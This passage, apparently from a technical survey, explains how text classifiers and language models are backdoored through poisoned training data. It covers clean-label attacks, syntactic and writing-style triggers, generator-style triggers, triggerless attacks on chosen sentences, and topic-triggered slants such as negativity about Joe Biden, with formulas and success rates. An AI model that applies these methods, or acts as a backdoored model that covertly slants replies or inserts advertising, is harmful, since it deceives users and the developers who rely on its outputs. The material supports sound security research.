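| Clean sentences | 0.929 |
| Syntactic rewriting | 0.177 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.692 |
| Language-model rewriting, biblical style | 0.867 |
| Language-model rewriting, tweet style | 1.000 |
| Language-model rewriting, no set style | 1.000 |
| Language-model rewriting, single style attribute (five versions) | 0.933 to 1.000 |

The single-attribute attacks are You and Lowd's own. Instead of imitating everything about biblical English, for example, they use only its old-fashioned diction.

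With a score of 0.177, the syntactic attack was not a clean-label attack in Turner and colleagues' sense, even though the attacker had changed no labels. Someone checking labels could spot most of the poisoned samples, so the attack loses its main advantage over a dirty-label one. According to You and Lowd, false labels may also help such an attack succeed, so its success rate cannot show how well a truly clean-label version would work.

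The printed examples show how the label gets lost. One review praises a director with "Campanella gets the tone just right", but its syntactic version ends "it's weird in the middle of a lot of sad". Yan, Gupta and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, suspect that many long, complicated sentences do not fit the prescribed structure. In their human test on SST-2, syntactic rewriting also came last, but with a much better score of 0.62. Biblical style scored 0.80, and their attack, which replaces and inserts individual words, scored 0.78.

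The low score in You and Lowd's test may partly reflect how they choose poisoned samples. They prefer rewritten texts that a clean model misclassifies, and a positive review that has lost its praise fits that criterion well. If the students saw texts chosen this way, the score understates how often syntactic rewriting preserves the label in general. The high scores were easier to reach because You and Lowd told the language model which sentiment to write. Those scores show that the stored labels were right, which is all a clean-label attack needs, but not that the rewritten texts kept the original opinions.

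The samples were also small. You and Lowd excluded texts with missing answers, and a score of 0.692 corresponds to 9 texts out of 13. The difference between 0.933 and 1.000 is probably a single text, but the gap between 0.177 and the score for clean sentences is far too wide for small samples to explain. The choice of readers also matters. For a similar test, You, Hammoudeh and Lowd first recruited workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, but their answers were barely better than chance even on unaltered sentences, so the researchers hired five graduate students instead.

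### Why a correct label weakens the trigger

Correct labels can make a model much less likely to learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues tried a standard image backdoor with poisoned samples drawn only from the target class. Even when they poisoned 25% of the images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one class.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a classifier adds a score for the trigger, w, to a score for the rest of the text, and converts the sum into p, the probability of the stored label. Training lowers the loss −log p, and with the standard logistic function the slope of the loss is

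d(−log p)/dw = −(1 − p)

Each training step therefore raises w in proportion to 1 − p. For a correctly labelled review that already has p = 0.99, the effect on the trigger's score is scaled by 0.01. A dirty-label sample, whose content makes the stored label look very unlikely, may start at p = 0.01, so its effect is scaled by 0.99.

An attacker can strengthen the trigger's effect without changing the label by making the text harder to classify. Turner and colleagues did this with images. In one version, they moved an image's latent vector towards another class, decoded it, and then added a separate trigger. CARA instead moves a sentence's vector to add the trigger itself.

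*KALLIMA* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to text. The attacker trains several classifiers of their own and hides each word of a sentence in turn to see how much it contributes to the correct label. The attacker then replaces the most important words with similar ones until the label's probability has fallen by a set amount, and adds the trigger afterwards. Using several classifiers makes the text more likely to be hard for a victim model to classify, even when the attacker doesn't know that model's design.

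In one example, a news item in the category "World" reports a link between genetic mutations and cot death. Replacing "cot" with "sleep" lowered the probability of "World" from 0.9946 to 0.9117, and replacing "mutations" with "mutants" lowered it to 0.6966. By the formula above, the pull on the trigger's score grows about 56-fold, from 0.0054 to 0.3034. The new sentence still fits the category, but it links genetic mutants with "sleep death", so even this careful method preserves the label better than the meaning.

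Chen and colleagues compared three versions of each of four attacks on SST-2, poisoning 10% of the positive samples, which is 5% of the whole training set. The figures are success rates against BERT-based classifiers.

| Trigger | Dirty-label | Plain clean-label | Clean-label with KALLIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 87.72% | 54.41% | 82.64% |
| Rare word | 100% | 56.21% | 98.79% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 95.33% | 100% |
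| Back-translation | 81.03% | 66.72% | 80.02% |

To create a back-translation trigger, the attacker translates a sentence into Chinese and back. This tends to make the sentence more formal, and the model learns to respond to the formality. On AG News, a set of news items in four categories, KALLIMA raised this trigger's success rate from 32.83% to 71.58% with 2.5% of the training set poisoned. The fixed-sentence trigger gained little because it already worked well with correct labels.

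Larger drops in probability made the attack more successful, which is consistent with the explanation. Chen and colleagues also measured how much each word in the news example contributed to the prediction. The trigger "bb" stood out in the model trained with KALLIMA but not in the plain clean-label model. This is only one example, so the link between probability drops and attack success is stronger evidence. When five annotators labelled samples from SST-2, they agreed with the assigned labels about as often for the hardened texts as for the plain clean-label ones, and much more often than for the dirty-label ones.

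An attacker can choose texts that are already hard to classify instead of making texts harder. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, poisoned the samples to which a separate classifier gave the lowest probability of their correct label. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the average success rate across 48 combinations of model, dataset and attack was 67.7%, compared with 42.2% for randomly chosen samples. They ranked the texts before adding the trigger, so their ranking could not favour sentences that the rewriting had spoiled, as You and Lowd's can.

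The average somewhat exaggerates the benefit. In one of the random-selection results, the victim model labeled only 49.9% of clean sentences correctly in a two-label task, so it had learned neither the task nor the trigger. The gain also varied widely between rewriting triggers. Against BERT, the success rate of syntactic rewriting on long IMDB reviews rose from 40.7% to 95.3%, but that of biblical style on short SST-2 sentences rose only from 28.0% to 30.7%.

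Hardening may no longer be necessary for images. *Checkerboard* (2026) calculates a trigger pattern from a formula, without training a model or studying the data, and outperformed earlier clean-label attacks that also limited how much they changed each image. But an attacker can't change words as imperceptibly as pixels. Lyu sees this as the main difficulty of clean-label attacks on text, because the trigger has to fit the original sentence without distorting its meaning.

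## Sentence structure and writing style as triggers

An attacker can change a sentence's form without changing its meaning. "The soup at this café is always cold" and "When you order soup at this café, it is always cold" make the same complaint, but only the second begins with a subordinate clause. If few reviews in the training data begin that way, and the attacker ensures that nearly all of those that do are labelled "positive", a classifier can learn to treat the opening as a sign of praise.

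### A rare sentence structure

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, were the first to use sentence structure as a trigger. A parser, which is a program that analyses grammar, turns a sentence into a tree of phrases and smaller phrases. A syntactic template keeps only the top two levels of that tree. The template of "I like apples." is S(NP)(VP)(.), meaning a sentence that consists of a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. The trigger was this template:

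S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.)

SBAR stands for a subordinate clause, as *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) explains. In the longer soup sentence, the subordinate clause runs up to the comma, the noun phrase is "it", and the verb phrase is "is always cold".

The template has to be rare in the victim's training data, because each correctly labeled clean sentence that uses it can weaken the link between the template and the attacker's target label. The attacker's software must also be able to produce it. Qi and colleagues used SCPN, a neural network that takes a sentence and a template and writes a paraphrase meant to fit both. SCPN handles familiar templates best, so they took the 20 most common templates in SCPN's training data, counted how often each occurred in the victim's data, and chose the rarest. They then discarded paraphrases that repeated words or had very high perplexity.

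When 20% of all training samples were rewritten and relabelled, the attack succeeded against BERT on 98.2% of triggered inputs from SST-2, 99.2% of those from a dataset of offensive language and 99.9% of those from AG News. The backdoored models' accuracy on clean inputs was at most 1.3 percentage points below that of a clean model.

Qi and colleagues also tried more common templates on SST-2.

| Template | Share of training sentences | ASR | Clean accuracy |
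|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement, like "I like apples." | 32.16% | 88.90% | 86.64% |
| Noun phrase standing alone | 17.20% | 94.23% | 89.72% |
| Two clauses joined by a comma and a conjunction | 5.60% | 95.01% | 90.15% |
| Subordinate clause first (the chosen trigger) | 0.01% | 96.94% | 90.35% |

Rarity helps, as they expected, but the result for the most common template is harder to explain. Almost a third of the training sentences had that template, and presumably about half of those were negative. A model that took the template as a sign of praise would mislabel most of these negative sentences and lose about 14 points of accuracy. The backdoored model's accuracy was only 3.7 points lower than with the rarest template. It must have distinguished SCPN's sentences from human ones with the same template partly by something else, such as clumsy wording. This fits the conclusion of *Rethink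 the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* that the intended trigger is not the main reason such attacks succeed.

Qi and colleagues suspect that more powerful models are more vulnerable because they learn syntax better. To test this, they froze each victim model and trained a small classifier to recognise SCPN's paraphrases from the model's internal vectors. The classifier was right 78.4% of the time for an LSTM, 96.6% for BERT, and 93.2% for a BERT model further trained on clean data. The attack's success rates on SST-2 were 93.1%, 98.2% and 91.5% respectively. They take these results as confirmation, but the attack succeeded slightly more often on the LSTM than on the retrained BERT, even though the LSTM had by far the lowest recognition score.

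Researchers still use the same template as a standard test. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) applies it to 10% of the samples outside the target class.

### Choosing a style

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes style as the patterns of wording and sentence construction that do not depend on meaning. Its attack, StyleBkd, rewrites training samples with STRAP, a style-transfer system based on GPT-2. To teach STRAP biblical English, its developers paraphrase biblical sentences into neutral English, then train a model to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. The trained model can then rewrite other text, such as a film review, in a biblical style.

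StyleBkd's attacker chooses the style by experiment. The attacker trains the victim model to classify sentences as original or rewritten in each candidate style, then picks the style with the highest accuracy. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was 94.7% for biblical English, and the resulting backdoor also had a success rate of 94.7%. Poetry, Shakespeare and song lyrics scored slightly lower on both measures, and tweets scored much lower, at 78.4% and 72.3%. A comparison by You and colleagues suggests why tweets did worse. When STRAP rewrote "routine, harmless diversion and little else" as a tweet, the sentence came out unchanged, so it contained no trigger.

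Qi and colleagues worried that a victim model might not learn something as abstract as style, so they added an auxiliary loss:

L = L_t + L_a

L_t is the usual error on the labels. L_a is the error of an extra classifier, attached to the victim model's internal vectors, that predicts whether each training sample is poisoned. Adding L_a raised the attack's success rate on SST-2 from 92.2% to 94.7%, but it requires control over the training process, so 92.2% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can only tamper with data. With L_a, StyleBkd reached 90.7% on hate speech and 97.6% on AG News. Qi and colleagues tuned the poisoning rate to maximise success while aiming to keep the drop in clean accuracy below 3 points.

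A style trigger can amount to a few distinctive words. StyleBkd turned "a stunning lyrical work" into "a mighty work of the lord", and another of its outputs contains "thereof". If such words occur in many poisoned reviews, the victim model can learn them instead of the style, as it might learn "waitress" from CARA's reviews.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces LISM, an attack that explicitly aims to avoid such words. LISM also uses style-transfer models, but it paraphrases each sentence dynamically and relies on almost no shared words or phrases. Pan and colleagues tested it with three styles on five model designs and three security-related tasks. Avoiding such words is probably easier with a style defined by long sentences than with Biblical English, which has its own vocabulary.

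*AdvBDGen* (2024) raises two other objections to style triggers. Rewriting sentences in a chosen style doesn't guarantee that the victim model will learn that style, and people who happen to write in it may activate the backdoor by accident. StyleBkd's recognition test reduces the first risk but provides little information about the second, because it compares rewritten sentences only with the victim's training data.

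### The trace of the generator

Rewritten text also carries traces of the program that wrote it, even if nobody asked for a particular style. In back-translation, which Chen and colleagues used in their KALLIMA experiments, the trigger is whatever regularities the translation software leaves behind.

*ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* extends the idea to language models. In its attack, BGMAttack, ChatGPT paraphrases each text while keeping its sentiment and approximate length, and ChatGPT's typical word choices serve as the trigger. The attacker uses ChatGPT as a black box, sending it text and reading the reply without seeing how it works.

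Suppose the language model chooses each word w_i with probability q, given the words before it, and a human writer would choose it with probability p. The evidence that the model wrote the text is the sum

Σ log [q(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1}) / p(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1})]

If each word contributes 0.1 on average, the total for a 19-word text is 1.9, and the language model is about 7 times as likely as a human to produce that text. For a 231-word text, the total is 23.1 and the ratio is about 10 billion. A classifier doesn't calculate this sum, but longer texts give it more evidence to learn from. The experiments show the same tendency. Below are the success rates against BERT after the attacker rewrote and relabelled about 15% of the training data.

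| Dataset | Average length in words | Syntactic template | Back-translation | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, after further clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19 | 97.6% | 83.8% | 90.2% | 56.1% |
| AG News | 38 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| Amazon reviews | 79 | 43.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 92.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 136 | 42.6% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| IMDB reviews | 231 | 58.2% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 88.0% |

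ChatGPT's average is 97.35%, which falls to 83.6% if the victim then trains the model on clean data for three more passes. SST-2 is also the smallest dataset, so its lower figures may not be due to length alone. But AG News has the most training data, and ChatGPT still did slightly worse there than on the three sets of longer reviews.

The syntactic attack shows the opposite pattern because a template describes one sentence and a review usually has several. In one Amazon review, a customer complains that a piece of jewellery was not sterling silver and turned her finger green. SCPN reduced this to "when it did it, this product was not true to its words". ChatGPT kept every complaint but changed the finger to a "digit" with "a green hue". Back-translation with mBART kept the green fingers but changed the remark about sterling silver to "It is not British lean meat".

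An attacker who uses a text generator's writing style as the trigger has to use the same generator again when the victim model is in use, but companies keep updating their generators. Other people who ask ChatGPT to polish a review may also activate the backdoor unknowingly.

### Styles on request

A large language model can write in a style from a description alone, so the attacker no longer needs a collection of biblical texts or a specially trained style-transfer model. For their attack LLMBkd, Wencong You and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write in 14 styles, including those of Jane Austen, a sports commentator, a 1940s gangster film and a sheep.

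The poisoned samples added to SST-2 equalled 1% of the clean training data, or about 69 reviews. Attacks on RoBERTa succeeded 96.7% of the time with biblical English, 96.6% with Generation Z slang and 97.5% with sports commentary. StyleBkd's biblical English reached only 45.0% and the syntactic template 51.8%, although both also benefited from the selection of samples that were hard for a clean model to classify. Unlike those in the ChatGPT experiments, these attacks were intended to be clean-label, which makes their success with so few samples more remarkable.

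You et al. also removed an accidental trigger, the formatting of the rewritten texts. SST-2's sentences are in lower case, with extra spaces around punctuation, while GPT-3.5 and STRAP tend to use standard capitalisation and spacing. A victim model could therefore recognise poisoned samples by their capital letters. You et al. reformatted the rewritten texts to match the dataset, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Some of StyleBkd's original success on SST-2 may therefore have come from formatting.

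They also asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts in no particular style. At the same 1% poisoning rate, this attack succeeded on 39.7% of inputs from SST-2 and 96.1% from AG News. On HSOL, a dataset of abusive messages, about 58 poisoned samples gave a success rate of 85.4%. A clean model might have made some of the same errors, but GPT-3.5's default prose is probably easy to recognise among abusive messages. In a later test on SST-2, You and Lowd used Llama 3 for plain rewriting, and the attack succeeded only 10.9% of the time even at a 5% poisoning rate. The instructions also differed, so the change of generator may not fully explain the lower rate.

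You and Lowd call their single-attribute attack AttrBkd, and they describe three ways to find a suitable attribute:

- A language model lists the stylistic features of samples from an existing attack. The attacker groups similar descriptions and chooses one that occurs often.
- A system called LISA scores clean texts on 768 readable attributes, such as whether the author avoids numbers. The attacker chooses one that rarely ranks among a text's 100 most prominent attributes.
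- A language model invents new attributes after seeing a few examples.

The table compares the first method with four other attacks on RoBERTa. The number of poisoned samples was 5% of the clean training set, or 346 for SST-2, 5,400 for AG News and about 3,400 for Blog, a dataset for guessing bloggers' age groups. You and Lowd selected the most effective samples for every attack and averaged the results over five runs.

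| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 95.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Syntactic template | 80.6% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| StyleBkd, biblical style | 66.5% | 86.1% | 90.1% |
| LLMBkd, biblical style | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| AttrBkd, one biblical attribute | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

On AG News and Blog, all the attacks except StyleBkd are so close to 100% that their order means little. Blog is also a weak test because even a clean model predicts the age group correctly only 55.2% of the time. Comparing StyleBkd with LLMBkd is more informative because both use biblical English and differ mainly in the generator. On SST-2, changing the generator raised attack success by 33 points, while reducing the style to its old-fashioned diction made no measurable difference.

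The choice of attribute matters more for the other two methods. On SST-2, four attributes from LISA gave success rates from 58.8% to 99.2%, and four invented ones gave 83.6% to 99.4%. You and Lowd also derived an attribute from the syntactic attack, the use of "short, choppy sentences", which succeeded 99.8% of the time. This attribute has little to do with the attack's template, which opens a sentence with a subordinate clause. A language model produced the attribute by describing SCPN's sentences, and their choppiness may have been more noticeable than their template.

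### Triggers for models that write

A model that writes replies doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, so the attacker has to make it output text they have chosen. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, imagine a company that uses a supplier's language model to answer support tickets. If a ticket contains a passage in the trigger style, the model answers normally and adds a sentence advertising the attacker's website. Their attack, BadStyle, uses six styles: three literary ones (Bible, poetry and Shakespeare) and three closer to everyday writing (informal, legal and structured, which means step by step).

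Ordinary fine-tuning counts every token of the reply equally. If the normal answer has 200 tokens and the attacker's sentence has 10, the sentence accounts for less than 5% of the tokens. The model can improve a good deal without learning when to add it. Wei and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary loss with two parts. Write x̂ for a triggered input, x for a clean one, y for the normal answer and t_1 to t_n for the tokens of the attacker's sentence:

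L_force = E[−(1/n) Σ log P(t_i | x̂, y, t_1 … t_{i−1})]

L_sup = E[−(1/n) Σ log(1 − P(t_i | x, y, t_1 … t_{i−1}))]

L_force falls as the model becomes more likely to add the attacker's sentence after a triggered input, and L_sup falls as the model becomes less likely to add it after a clean one. Both average over that sentence alone, so a long answer does not dilute them. StyleBkd's auxiliary loss helps a model recognise the trigger, whereas L_force and L_sup together mainly strengthen the response to it.

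Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with a poisoning rate of 20%. They then tested the models on support tickets, which were not in the training data. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1.

| Style | ASR on Alpaca, ordinary loss | ASR on Alpaca, auxiliary loss added | ASR on tickets | False activations on tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 50.5% | 96.0% | 100% | 2.5% |
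| Poetry | 10.5% | 73.5% | 100% | 5.5% |
| Shakespeare | 11.0% | 94.0% | 97.5% | 3.5% |
| Informal | 8.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Legal | 2.0% | 63.0% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Structured | 1.5% | 94.0% | 97.5% | 2.5% |

The auxiliary loss raised success by about 30 points on average across the six styles and four models. Most of that gain came from LLaMA-3.1, where success rose by 71 points on average, compared with 17 on the other three models. L_sup did not reliably prevent false activations, in which the model adds the sentence without the trigger. On Alpaca, false activations became less frequent for five of the six styles on Phi-4 but more frequent for five of the six on LLaMA-3.1.

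A high success rate doesn't show that a trigger works as intended if the backdoor also activates on ordinary text. LLaMA-3.1 added the attacker's sentence to 90.0% of replies to tickets in legal style, but also to 73.5% of replies to unaltered tickets, a difference of only 16.5 percentage points. On Alpaca, the false activation rate for the legal style was only 13.0%, so a model that learns to distinguish a trigger style in one kind of text may not do so in another. DeepSeek-14B also had a high false activation rate, 36.5%, when the trigger was structured writing.

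The most extreme case was the older method, in which ChatGPT rewrites the text in no particular style. With this method, DeepSeek-14B added the sentence to 98.5% of replies to rewritten tickets and 97.5% of replies to untouched ones. Biblical English worked much better, with at least 97.0% success and at most 2.5% false activations on all four models. Customers presumably seldom write to a company in Biblical English, though they often write formally.

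Wei and colleagues also attacked a model without training it, by hiding instructions in its system prompt, the text that a supplier can place before every conversation. With biblical English as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 90.0% of the triggered tickets given to GPT-4. Because the attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, it is closer to a malicious setting than to the trained backdoors described so far.

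### What each generator holds fixed

The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker keeps constant while the words change. The success rates in the table are for SST-2, except for BadStyle's. The figures for Hidden Killer, back-translation and BGMAttack are for BERT, and those for StyleBkd, LLMBkd and AttrBkd are for RoBERTa.

| Attack | Held fixed | Free to vary | What the attacker needs | Reported success |
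|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | Syntactic template | Words | Parser and a paraphraser that follows templates | 98.2% with 1,384 relabelled samples (20% of the training set) |
| StyleBkd and LISM | Style | Words and structure | Style-transfer model | StyleBkd: 66.5% with 346 samples, labels kept (5% of the clean set) |
| Back-translation | Route through another language | Style and structure | Translation software | 83.8% with about 1,000 relabelled samples (15% of the training set) |
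| BGMAttack | Generator and its instructions | Style and structure | Access to a language model | 90.2% with about 1,000 relabelled samples (15% of the training set) |
| LLMBkd | Description of a broad style | Words and structure | Access to a language model | Biblical style: 96.7% with 69 clean-label samples (1% of the clean set) |
| AttrBkd | One stylistic attribute | All other features of style | Language model and a method for finding attributes | 99.7% with 346 clean-label samples (5% of the clean set) |
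| BadStyle | Style and the added sentence | Words and the rest of the reply | Language model and control of fine-tuning | Biblical style: 96.0% for LLaMA-3.1 on Alpaca at 20% |

The studies used different labels, victim models and methods of choosing samples, so their success rates cannot be used to rank the attacks. But the number of poisoned samples fell from more than 1,000 to 69, even though LLMBkd kept the labels correct, which normally makes a backdoor harder to plant. Part of the improvement came from selecting hard samples and much of the rest from the better generator, since StyleBkd had a success rate of only 45.0% with the same style, selection method and poisoning rate.

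### Strength and direction

None of these attacks has an equivalent of CARA's signature norm λ, the single number that sets the strength of the concept. An attacker can pick a rarer template or ask a language model for a subtler change in style, but there is no common unit for measuring these choices. The same request may also change one sentence much more than another.

AttrBkd comes closest to reducing the strength of a style, by keeping only one of the style's attributes. Its success on SST-2 suggests that full biblical English was a much stronger signal than the victim model needed to learn the backdoor.

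In other respects, rewriting in a style resembles adding a vector. *Patronus* (2025) found that style transfer moved texts a long way in a model's vector space and gathered them in a dense cluster, whereas the originals were spread out. CARA has a similar effect at λ = 2, where every poisoned vector lies within 30 degrees of the signature.

One could try to recover a signature from a style attack by averaging how far the rewriting t moves each sentence:

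δ = (1/N) Σ [enc(t(x_i)) − enc(x_i)]

This would describe the attack well only if all sentences moved in roughly the same direction. But sentences that start far apart and finish close together must have moved in different directions, so the centre of the cluster, (1/N) Σ enc(t(x_i)), is a better candidate. Chan and colleagues took the same kind of average over reviews containing "waitress". They could have used biblical sentences instead without changing the rest of CARA's procedure.

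Style and concept therefore look alike as vectors, and the attacker mainly chooses whether to specify the direction with a word, a set of examples or a written description. Earlier research on style transfer supports this view, since one line of work, as Qi and colleagues note, learned separate latent representations of style and meaning and changed only the style. AttrBkd also produced a topic trigger by accident. When You and Lowd derived a stylistic attribute from the inserted sentence about a 3D movie, they got an emphasis on 3D technology, which had a success rate of 72.0% as a trigger.

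Changing a sentence's style should leave its claims intact, whereas adding a waitress to a review makes a new claim. This difference matters most for natural language inference. In practice, the generators often change the claims anyway, as when StyleBkd brought "the lord" into a film review. Sentence structure is the most clearly distinct from meaning, because a parser can check a sentence against a template regardless of its topic.

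A trigger can also be a style that people already write in. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses African American Vernacular English as the trigger, so that a poisoned model becomes biased when it receives text in that dialect. People who speak the dialect can activate the backdoor by writing as they normally do.

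## Backdoors that need no edit to the input

When a dialect is the trigger, the attacker never has to touch the input. The function t, which turns a text into its triggered version, changes nothing, so t(x) = x. Certain ordinary inputs just receive the output the attacker wants. If X_t is the set of those inputs, a working backdoor meets these two conditions:

f(x) = y*, for inputs in X_t

f(x) = y, for all other inputs

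X_t can be a single sentence that the attacker chose before training, or include every text about a certain person, company or issue. Either way, the attacker acts only once, before or during training.

### One chosen sentence

An attacker who knows the exact wording of a negative review can make a classifier label it positive. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this by adding correctly labelled positive sentences to the training data, each with a vector very close to that of the review. The victim model learns to treat this small region as positive and therefore mislabels the review.

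To find such sentences, the attacker fine-tunes BERT on the clean training data and computes the vector h_t of the chosen review. The attacker then takes the 300 positive training sentences with the closest vectors. These may still be too far away, so the attacker rewords each sentence x into a version x' that solves the following problem:

minimise ||h(x') − h_t||²

subject to Sim(x', x) ≥ s_min and PPL(x') ≤ p_max

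Here h(x') is the vector of the reworded sentence, Sim measures how similar its meaning is to the original's, and PPL is its perplexity. The limit on similarity should keep the label correct, and the limit on perplexity should keep the sentence fluent.

BERT suggests up to 60 replacements for each word, and a filter removes antonyms. A ten-word sentence could then have about 6 × 10^17 versions, too many to try, so Gan and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It starts with versions that differ from the original by one word, combines pairs of them at random, favours those closest to the target h_t, and repeats. In one example, the algorithm changed "funniest" to "classiest" and "depressing" to "uninspiring" in a sentence about a film. These changes reduced the sentence's distance to the target from 212.3 to 101.6. The closest original training sentence was 157.1 away.

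Human annotators judged 99% to 100% of the labels correct, but the rewording can still change what a sentence claims. In one news item, it changed "developing nations" to "developed nations".

The attack works because a classifier's final layer can't easily separate two vectors that almost coincide. With two labels and a linear final layer, the model computes the score w·h + b and chooses the target label if the score is positive. The scores of the chosen review and a poisoned sentence differ by at most

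|w·h_t − w·h(x')| ≤ ||w|| ||h_t − h(x')||

If training pushes the poisoned sentence's score above this bound, the review must get the target label too. This argument assumes that the vectors don't move during training. They didn't move in the experiments, because Gan and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the layer on top of it. If a victim also updated the language model, the vectors might move apart, so the attack could be less successful.

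| Dataset | ASR, BERT-base | Clean accuracy (clean model) | ASR, BERT-large | Clean accuracy (clean model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.0% | 89.7% (92.3%) | 99.1% | 90.8% (93.1%) |
| OLID (offensive language) | 99.0% | 83.1% (84.1%) | 100% | 82.5% (83.8%) |
| AG News | 92.8% | 92.5% (93.6%) | 96.7% | 90.1% (93.5%) |

About 40 poisoned samples were enough for SST-2. The poisoned shares of the three training sets were roughly 0.7%, 0.4% and 0.3%. Gan and colleagues also tuned the victim's learning rate on each dataset to make the attack succeed. An attacker who only supplies data couldn't do that.

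These success rates measure something different from those for other attacks. Hidden Killer's 98.2% means that one poisoned model mislabels nearly every sentence with the trigger. Gan and colleagues tried their attack 300 times, so 98.0% means that 294 attempts succeeded, each giving the attacker control over one sentence. The poisoned vectors surround a single point, so another negative review, whose vector is somewhere else, remains outside the attacker's control. The attacker also can't bring that review under control by adding a word or style to it.

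The backdoored model may still misclassify some sentences the attacker did not choose. On SST-2, BERT-base's drop in clean accuracy amounts to about 47 more errors among 1,800 test sentences. To target more inputs, Gan and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors in one model or rewording new inputs so that their vectors are close to that of the input already targeted, though rewording would again mean editing the input.

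The attack also works less well if the chosen sentence is reworded before it reaches the model. Filtering out words that make a text less fluent left the success rate at 98%, because the attacker had added nothing to the sentence. Translating inputs into German and back reduced it to 88%, and paraphrasing them with a fixed syntactic template reduced it to 76%.

### A topic as the trigger

An attacker who wants to influence many conversations can choose a topic that users will bring up themselves. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, poisoned a language model so that it answered questions about a topic as if each one included an extra instruction, such as to be negative about Joe Biden. The user never writes or sees this instruction, which they call a virtual prompt. If p is the virtual prompt and X_t contains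 all requests about the topic, the model M should behave as follows:

M(x) = a reply to x and p together, if x is in X_t

M(x) = a reply to x alone, otherwise

CARA had to write its concept into each review, but here the topic is already in the request. Yan and colleagues made the poisoned samples by having ChatGPT generate requests about the topic, then giving these requests and the virtual prompt to another language model, the teacher. They paired each original request with the teacher's slanted reply and left out the virtual prompt, so the victim model has to learn the slant from these examples.

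Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca 7B, a version of Llama that its developers had fine-tuned on 52,000 requests and replies. They replaced 520 of these examples, or 1%, and tested the poisoned model on 200 new requests per topic. ChatGPT judged whether each reply was positive, neutral or negative. These are the shares of negative replies.

| Topic | Clean model | Clean model with the instruction written out | Poisoned model | Teacher with the instruction written out |
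|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The poisoned model's replies were about as negative as its teacher's, and much more negative than those of a clean Alpaca that was given the instruction explicitly. The slanted training examples had to be about the topic. When the examples instead applied the same virtual prompt to random requests, only 10.5% of replies about Biden were negative.

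For Biden, 26 poisoned samples were enough to make 26% of replies negative, and 52 raised that to 40%. Using more than 520 had little further effect, probably because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, give no opportunity for criticism. Positive slants also worked, but the clean model already gave positive replies about Biden and OpenAI more than 80% of the time, which limited the possible increase. For abortion, the share of positive replies rose from 35.5% to 73.0%.

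Ordinary examples about the topic weaken the backdoor, just as clean sentences with the same structure would weaken a syntactic trigger. With 260 poisoned samples, adding 520 unbiased examples about Biden reduced the share of negative replies from 44.5% to 13.0%. A developer can't do this for every topic an attacker might choose.

Yan and colleagues had more success when they asked ChatGPT to rate the training examples and deleted those with low ratings, since a slanted reply often answers the request poorly. This reduced the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.03% for negative replies about OpenAI and to 0.15% for negative replies about Biden. But the rate fell only to 0.70% for negative replies about abortion, and it rose to 1.14% for positive replies about Biden. The filter also deleted about 82% of the training set.

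### Topics and tokens compared

Yan and colleagues assumed that the attacker can only add training data. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das and colleagues assumed that the attacker builds the model, controls all of its training and publishes it. Such an attacker can poison any amount of the data. The researchers ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023. They used the topics of Biden, OpenAI and abortion, and poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning data.

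They tested three ways of planting a topic trigger. Virtual prompt injection (VPI) used replies from GPT-4. The other two used Llama's own replies, one in ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies. They compared these with two attacks that use token triggers, EmbedX and the Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA). CBA requires several trigger words in different parts of the input. Requests in the token attacks were on the same topics but also contained the trigger words.

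GPT-5-nano rated how negative the replies were, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13 and answered 46% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives averages over all topics and poisoning rates for the attacks meant to make replies more negative, before and after two defences, CROW and CleanGen.

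| Attack | Trigger | Negativity | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 40% |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 29% |
| SFT | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 32% |
| EmbedX | Tokens | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% |
| CBA | Tokens | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 40% |

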